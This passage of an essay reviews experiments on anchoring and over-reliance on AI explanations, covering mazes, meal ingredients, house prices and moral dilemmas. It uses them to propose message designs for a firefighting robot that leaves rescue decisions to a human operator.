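### First impressions of the robot

People can also anchor on an early impression of the machine. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, gave students software that recognised actions and objects in cooking videos, and asked them to check whether kitchen staff followed rules such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. One group started with four rules that the software handled well, and another with four that it handled badly. In each group, about half the students saw explanations, which showed the relevant video segments, what the software had detected in them and how confident it was. The researchers analysed data from 110 students.

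Students who saw the software's weaknesses first made significantly fewer errors. The order accounted for about 6% of the variation in errors, a moderate effect (partial η² = 0.058). But these students underestimated how well the software recognised the things it was good at. Explanations had no significant effect on errors and did not remove the effect of the order.

The explanations did affect confidence. The students had to predict how the software would classify 12 images, and got 60% right both with and without explanations, when guessing would have given 50%. But those who had seen explanations were more confident in their predictions. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, found something similar with SHAP, the method behind the firefighting robot's feature contributions. In studies with 40 and 107 people, participants felt they understood the AI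 less well once the researchers had examined their understanding.

Introducing the robot on easy fires could therefore lead operators to trust it too much, and explaining its decisions might only make them more confident that they understand it. But operators who see its failures first may ignore a good estimate when they need it.

### When checking is easy

So far, explanations seem rather poor at preventing over-reliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that in earlier experiments, checking an explanation took about as much work as doing the task. People often just accept the answer when checking is that much work, but they will probably check more if an explanation makes it much easier.

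The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some groups, it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

In the first study, 340 people solved easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50) mazes. Without an explanation, people accepted wrong answers more often in medium mazes than in easy ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference in easy and medium mazes but reduced over-reliance in hard ones. The estimated reduction was 1.74 (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76), measured in units of the study's statistical model rather than percentage points.

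Both the form and the content of the explanation mattered. Another 170 people received the same path in words, such as "left, up, right". They relied on wrong answers about as much as people with no explanation did. Compared with people who saw the highlighted path, they relied on wrong answers more, by an estimated 1.63 in both medium and hard mazes. In an exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer, but the group was too small to show that over-reliance would always disappear.

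The results agree with those of Bansal and colleagues. A highlighted phrase in a beer review may be real evidence for the AI's answer even if the review as a whole supports the opposite answer, so people still have to read all of it. In a maze, however, a path through a wall is certainly wrong. A long narrative from a language model is probably more like the review than the maze, because it takes time to read and a false step can sound as reasonable as a true one.

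At the fire, the robot could draw the crew's route on a floor plan that also shows the live temperature of each room. The operator would see at once if the route went through a burning corridor, whereas the sentence "The route avoids the hottest rooms" would give them nothing to check. But the maze experiments used explanations that always revealed the AI's mistake, and explanations in real use may not. If a faulty sensor shows the corridor as cool, the floor plan will look fine and the operator may be more confident in a bad route.

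### Hurry, expertise and stakes

An operator at a fire has less time for checking than a participant in an online experiment. *From Text to Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which people under time pressure followed AI suggestions blindly and decided faster but less accurately. Time pressure didn't increase over-reliance in the simulation with military drone operators. The effect may depend on how obvious the mistake is. An operator can see in two seconds that a suggested route goes through flames, but not that an estimate of the time to collapse is unrealistic.

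Expertise only partly protects people from anchoring. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) reviews a study in which showing an AI's confidence anchored people who knew little about the subject. An experienced fire officer has more independent knowledge to set against the robot's figure. However, the experienced judges who heard the prosecutor's demand were anchored too. Nourani and colleagues also cite their earlier experiment, in which a bad first impression lowered experts' trust in a system, while novices adjusted their trust as they saw more of it.

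The 2024 review also describes a comparison in which people who thought aloud while using graphs of feature contributions showed anchoring, but people who saw similar examples did not. This was apparently because the examples led them to assess the AI's predictions more carefully. This is a reason for a firefighting robot to show past fires, provided the operator has time to look at them.

The effect of an explanation can also depend on how much a person enjoys demanding thought. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when an AI was wrong and not very confident, explaining the individual prediction reduced over-reliance among people who don't particularly enjoy such thought, but increased it among people who do. One might have expected the reverse. One guess is that people who enjoy thinking engaged with the explanation and found reasons to believe it. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected this trait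 to matter in their hard mazes but found no clear effect.

People seem to accept fewer wrong answers when the stakes are higher. In another of the maze studies, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and they accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate (estimated difference 0.93, interval 0.41 to 1.46). An operator with lives at stake has a much stronger reason to check, but every minute of checking may reduce the victim's chances of survival.

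Whether explanations anchor people depends on many conditions, so a single verdict would be misleading. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise finds that the value of AI support depends on the task, and recommends measuring both how well people recover from the AI's errors and how confident they feel. The risk of anchoring appears greatest when an explanation is used to justify a recommendation that the person can't easily check.

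### What carries over to moral decisions?

Researchers could measure over-reliance in these experiments because every maze had one exit and every student passed or failed. Bansal and colleagues left out ambiguous reviews because they couldn't have scored the answers. For the same reason, they would have left out a decision on which two experienced fire officers disagree. Applying the results of these experiments to moral decisions is therefore an inference, and over-reliance could be higher or lower in those decisions.

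The anchoring effect may be stronger when there is no agreed answer. In Bansal and colleagues' sample, 13% of participants said they followed the AI when they couldn't decide for themselves. An operator torn between the victim and the crew is in the same position and may welcome anything that settles the matter.

However, people may hold their moral convictions more firmly than their guesses about students. Their γ in the equation would then be high, so the machine's output would count for less. This is consistent with Wolff's finding that utilitarian advice hardly affected choices about sacrifice, but not with the cadets who changed their answers twice.

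Rastogi and colleagues could tell that the 24-point shift towards the AI's prediction was a change for the worse because they knew the right answers. Without known right answers, as in a moral decision, the same shift could mean that operators deferred to the robot or that they recognised a good point.

Explanations that are easy to check will also help with only part of a moral decision. The operator can check whether the corridor is on fire, whether the crew agreed to a temperature limit, and how much time the robot's estimate leaves. But none of these checks will show whether the crew's safety has been given too little weight. An operator who has confirmed every fact on the screen might even feel that they have checked the decision itself, without having weighed one life against another.

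Another difference is that the people judging book reviews found out within seconds when the AI had misled them. A fire officer learns whether the victim survived, but not whether the risk was justified. An operator who starts out overestimating the robot's moral judgement may therefore never get the feedback that would correct them.

Bansal and colleagues worry that in fields such as medicine, where the law or morality requires a human to decide, explanations might simply reassure doctors and make them more likely to agree with the computer. Reassurance would be particularly bad at a fire, where the robot's explanation is supposed to make the operator realise how much depends on their decision.

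## Which designs leave the decision open?

Explaining a recommendation better doesn't reliably stop people from accepting a wrong one. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into those that help people understand the AI and those that encourage them to consider the evidence for themselves. The second approach suits the firefighting robot better, because an operator can fully understand the robot and still not have thought about the victim. But the main experiments were about meals, house prices and faulty arguments, and some methods that work for those tasks don't make sense for a moral decision.

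### Deciding before seeing the machine's view

Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt their quick judgements. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied this idea, called cognitive forcing, to people working with an AI. In the study, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to swap the ingredient with the most carbohydrates for one that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people either made their own choice first and could revise it after seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

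When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% and 27% of the time, respectively, compared with 49% for people without any AI. On a stricter measure that also took the replacement into account, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, which was not significant. Across all the meals, forcing didn't make people more accurate, so they presumably made slightly less use of the AI when it was right. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer having people decide first over making them wait 30 seconds.

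People found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked the system and trusted the AI more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A fire service that let its operators choose their favourite screen might therefore end up with the most misleading one. The designs may also help some people more than others. On the stricter measure, people who enjoy demanding thought improved from 2% to 11% correct when the AI was wrong, while the others showed no significant improvement. However, both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient.

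The firefighting robot, which makes no recommendation, could withhold its list of consequences until the operator has seen the facts and made a provisional choice. The operator would then read the list and confirm or change that choice. The list couldn't influence the first choice, and the fire service could see how often operators changed their choice after reading it.

Asking the operator for a choice also makes it clear that the decision is theirs. But if they commit to keeping the crew out before reading that the victim may die, they may treat that risk as already dealt with. Their first answer then anchors the decision. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes studies in which radiologists who decided first made less use of an AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

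A recommendation can also sway people who have already decided. The cadets in Tossell's study and the participants in Wolff's fourth study all chose an answer before reading any advice, and many still changed it afterward.

### Evidence for and against every option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes *evaluative AI*, which makes no recommendation. It provides evidence for and against every option, and the person chooses which option to examine. Miller illustrates the idea with two imaginary friends who give advice. Bluster always says what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives evidence for and against it, and never offers an answer. When Miller's audience at a talk was asked, three of more than 100 people said they would prefer Bluster. Miller argues that most explainable AI is like Bluster. He includes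 contrastive explanations, because they defend the recommended option and argue against the others.

Miller cites a study in which trainee anaesthetists who fixated on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. An experienced fire officer will have a first reaction, so it may be better to test it than to suppress it. But a robot that argued against every first reaction would push all operators to change their minds, including those who had been right about the facts. It is safer for the robot to show both sides and ask the operator to find the best objection.

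Le and colleagues built a system of this kind with a measure called weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log [probability of the fact if the hypothesis is true / probability of the fact if it is false]

Suppose the hypothesis is that the burning building will stand long enough for a rescue. If cracks like the ones in the wall appear in 20% of buildings that stand and 60% of those that collapse, their weight as evidence is log(0.2/0.6), or −1.10. A reading that is twice as common in buildings that stand as in those that collapse has a weight of +0.69. If the two are independent, their weights add up to −0.41, so together they count against the hypothesis.

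The formula doesn't work for the moral decision. Records of past fires don't show whether sending the crew in was right, so nobody can calculate how much more common a promise to the victim is in cases where it was. The robot can list the promise as a consideration, but any weight it attached would be the designer's opinion. Miller acknowledges part of this gap in his own comparison of designs. He credits evaluative AI with helping people find options, judge outcomes and make trade-offs, but not with working out how much the people affected care about each outcome.

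In the experiment, 302 people judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of them. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for it, a second saw the same evidence without the answer, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices.

| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence only, answer hidden | Evidence on every price |
|---|---|---|---|
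| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Time taken | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Hiding the answer reduced over-reliance by about 20 percentage points. Hiding it without showing the evidence on the other prices also made people miss many correct answers, apparently because they couldn't tell what the evidence was for.

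Whether the third design is better overall depends on how accurate the model is. If the model had been right on 90% of the houses and people had behaved the same way, the group that saw its answer would have made mistakes on 23% to 26% of the houses, and the group that saw evidence on every price would have made mistakes on at least 27%. So when the robot usually gets a factual estimate right, such as the time to collapse, it should give the estimate. The case for withholding an answer is much stronger when there is no agreed correct answer.

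Evidence can also mislead people even without a recommendation. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and much of it counted strongly against a high one, but the correct answer was high. In a follow-up study where people explained their choices, everyone who saw all the evidence picked medium. At the fire, a balanced list would likewise repeat any mistake made by a faulty sensor.

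A study of educational tutoring, *AI Knows Best?* (2025), also supports leaving out the recommendation. On questions where the AI was wrong, people who received its suggestions made more mistakes than people who received none. In some conditions the AI misled tutors less often than lay people, but it still misled them often. When the screen showed only the AI's answer, tutors got about 66% of these questions wrong and lay people about 76%.

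The closest equivalent in a moral setting is the list of potential consequences that Verhagen and colleagues wrote for both options. Volunteers who saw it took over more decisions, which is some evidence that such a list raises awareness. It probably works because operators see the whole list without having to ask for it. In Miller's design, an operator who prefers to keep the crew out could ask only about that option and never read what a rescue might achieve.

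Miller expects evaluative AI to take more effort and thinks it best suits infrequent, important decisions for which people have time to explore their options. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, describes a similar role for it. The people judging houses didn't take longer with it, but their task wasn't urgent.

### Questions in place of statements

An AI can also turn its explanation into a question. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) compared this with ordinary explanations and with no feedback, using 210 participants who judged whether statements were logically valid. MIT Media Lab's project summary, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, reports that people were best at recognising flawed statements when the AI asked questions, and that they also became keener to check other sources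 before deciding. An operator who wants to know more before ordering a rescue is probably taking the decision seriously, though checking takes time.

A good question about a flawed statement points towards the mistake in it, but the decision about the victim contains no such mistake. A question can also be a warning, such as "Have you considered that the firefighters may die?", or make an option sound acceptable, as the question about the two computers did.

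The robot can avoid most of this problem by asking a question that fits any choice, such as "What is the strongest reason against your choice?" The question is the same whether or not the operator wants to send the crew in, and the operator, not the robot, chooses the reason. But the question adds no information. An operator who has forgotten the crew's agreement about the temperature can't name it as a reason, so the robot still has to report the facts.

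Cornelissen, Haselager and colleagues have proposed a *reflection machine* that asks professionals how they reached a decision instead of suggesting another answer, so that they stay actively involved. Lara and Deckers go further with their *Socratic assistant*, an AI that would help people improve their moral judgement through conversation. It would ask for their reasons, point out factual and logical problems, and leave the conclusion to them. Both proposals rest more on argument than on experiments.

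A Socratic conversation takes too long to have during a fire, but operators could have one in training. It is uncertain whether they would learn anything lasting. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a four-week study in which an AI used Socratic questioning among other techniques. The conversations corrected some false beliefs but didn't give people a lasting ability to spot falsehoods. Moral reasoning may be different, but a fire service shouldn't assume that one good conversation will still help an operator months later.

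### Competing values side by side

The cadets who received two opposite recommendations tended to write about the value that the second one emphasised. Based on their results, Tossell and colleagues suggest that a moral adviser should present competing values at the same time, make the trade-offs clear and encourage people to reflect, but they did not test this.

At the fire, such a display could have a column for each option and a row for each thing at stake: the victim's life, the crew's safety, the promise and the agreement. The operator would see that sending the crew in keeps the promise and breaks the agreement, which a list of consequences would not show.

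The layout doesn't remove order effects, since people still read one row before another. The choice of rows also matters, because listing "the victim's life" and "the victim's family" as two rows instead of one would make the rescue look better supported. A fire service should therefore choose the rows in advance and define them so that they don't overlap.

Tossell and colleagues also suggest building respect for ethical limits into the AI, if necessary as fixed constraints. This advice fits less well with leaving the choice open. It is sensible for an AI that recommends actions, and a robot should certainly refuse to present some options. But if the constraint were that no crew may enter above the temperature threshold, the robot would make the decision about the victim by leaving the rescue off the screen. It should omit an option only if the fire service has already ruled it out for everyone,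 and it should report that the option exists and who excluded it.

### On request or without asking?

A short message saves time, and the operator can ask for whatever it leaves out. People sometimes use this option heavily. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking study with 208 participants, in which 64% opened both evidence documents for every claim they judged and only three people never opened any. Participants rated the evidence as more useful than anything else on the screen.

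Even so, they used the AI's advice about 36% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 73% when it was right. Seeing the evidence alongside the recommendation didn't eliminate the recommendation's influence. Fact-checkers in an online study can also take their time, whereas the health professionals in the triage simulation left most explanations unread.

A robot should show information without being asked when the operator wouldn't know to ask for it. It must therefore show what is at stake, since operators won't ask about a problem they haven't noticed. An operator who sees "40 minutes to collapse", however, can easily wonder how reliable the estimate is and ask for the robot's track record. Feature contributions, past cases and the moral sensitivity score can also wait until the operator asks.

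### What if there is no time?

Time spent reflecting could lead to someone's death, but the firefighting simulation makes the delay from reading look much longer than it would be in a real fire. Volunteers in the simulation faced about 13 decisions per fire, and the less autonomous robot handed roughly nine of them over. If each of those nine took an extra 30 seconds, the total would be four and a half minutes. Because six seconds stand for a minute in the simulation, this would use up 45 of the 150 minutes before the building collapses. In a real fire of the same length, it would use up less than five.

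But if a half-minute delay reduces a critically injured victim's chance of survival by one percentage point, about one more victim will die in every 100 such rescues. The delay may still be justified if the extra thought prevents crews from dying in buildings they should never have entered. A fire service would have to estimate how many deaths the delay would cause and how many it would prevent, and both figures will vary with the kind of fire.

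Some of the delay can overlap with other work. While the operator thinks, the crew can put on breathing equipment and bring a hose to the entrance, and the robot can keep extinguishing fires. The operator needs to make clear that an instruction to get ready is not an order to enter. Otherwise, having a crew waiting at the door may make it hard for the operator to decide against sending them in.

Most of the thinking can happen before the mission. Fire officers, crews and operators can work through imagined rescues and discuss how much danger to accept for a given chance of saving someone. They can agree on what an operator may promise a victim and at what temperature a crew may refuse to go in. The robot can then repeat those agreements when they matter, as the surgical robot repeated the patient's earlier decision. They can also debate the wording of the messages while no lives are at stake,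 and operators will read a familiar format faster.

Training can lead operators to settle on an answer in advance instead of learning what to ask. An operator who has decided in training always to rescue a victim with 40 minutes left may do so by reflex, with no more thought than if the robot had made the decision. The values people state in advance can also be a poor guide to what they do, as they were in the pandemic simulation. During the mission, a prompt such as "What is different from the cases you practised?" could get the operator to check whether the earlier conclusion still applies.

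A list of consequences leads operators to take on extra decisions, and Verhagen and colleagues expect that more training and practice would help them cope. Tossell and colleagues recommend training people with real cases in which an AI's input was wrong, but neither group tested its suggestion.

If only two or three minutes are left, even a short prompt is too long, so the robot should show only the essential facts and the options. The fire service also has to decide beforehand what happens if the operator doesn't answer. It could pass the decision to the commander at the entrance, so that a person still makes it. If nobody acts, the crew stays outside, and the operator should know that.

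### Requirements for the robot's message

The evidence for these designs varies widely. In the table, "moral decisions" means an experiment on moral decisions or judgements supports the requirement. "Other tasks only" means the supporting experiments used questions with correct answers, and "argued" means the requirement rests on reasoning.

| Design question | Requirement | Support |
|---|---|---|
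| When should the robot speak? | At every morally sensitive decision, without a request, and in the same way whatever the operator prefers | Argued |
| What should it include? | What may happen to the people affected under each option | Moral decisions: volunteers took over more decisions, but the experiment didn't compare what they chose |
| | Relevant promises, agreements and duties | Argued |
| In what order? | The facts and a provisional choice first, then the consequences of all options | Other tasks only |
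| How should it word questions? | Without taking one of the options for granted | Moral decisions: a robot's question seemed to make damaging a computer more acceptable |
| How should it describe the options? | With the same kinds of detail and the same people in the same order | Argued |
| Should it show scores? | Factual estimates with their margin of error; the moral sensitivity score only on request | Other tasks only |
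| Should it recommend an option? | No | Moral decisions: recommendations changed the choices of cadets and of people in dilemma studies |
| How should it record the operator's reasons? | In the operator's own words, before and after the list of consequences | Argued |
| How should the fire service test it? | With mirrored versions, changes in facts that ought to matter, and a count of false alarms | Argued |

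The requirement that the robot not recommend a decision has the best support. The experiments behind it show that a recommendation influences what people decide, but they can't show that people decide well without one.

Recording operators' reasons lets others see what the operator knew and considered, which helps trace the decision back to a person. It also lets the fire service notice if operators keep repeating the robot's phrases as their own reasons. But operators who expect an investigation may give the reason that is easiest to defend. Speaking a few words is quicker than typing and probably less guarded. The record should also contain exactly what was on the screen, so nobody later blames an operator for ignoring a fact the robot never showed.

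For the burning office, suppose that the operator has told the victim that help is coming and that the crew has agreed to enter only below the temperature threshold. After the usual alarm, the first screen could read:

> A critically injured victim is in a burning office. It is expected to collapse in about 40 minutes, give or take 10. The victim's chances of survival are unknown, and the temperature is above the safety threshold. The firefighters will stay outside until you decide. Would you send them in or keep them out, and why?

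Once the operator has answered, the second screen appears:

> If you send firefighters in, the victim may survive, and firefighters may be injured or die. If you keep them out, the victim may die, and the firefighters stay safe. You told the victim that help is coming. The crew agreed to enter only below the threshold. What is the best reason against your choice? You can confirm or change it.

Together, the two screens have about 90 words, which take about 23 seconds to read at four words a second. With two short spoken answers, the whole exchange should take a little over half a minute. A floor plan with live temperatures would appear beside the text. If a second crew were coming, both screens would include "wait for them" as a third option.

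The promise favours a rescue and the agreement counts against one, but the robot lists both because they are relevant, not to balance the list. The 10-minute margin comes from the robot's record in similar fires, which the operator can open.

The message still has weaknesses. The robot has no good figures to make "may die" more precise. The second screen also mentions the victim before the firefighters under both options, and even this consistent order could favour the victim. If a mirrored test shows that it does, the designers will need another layout, such as one that shows the victim and the firefighters side by side.
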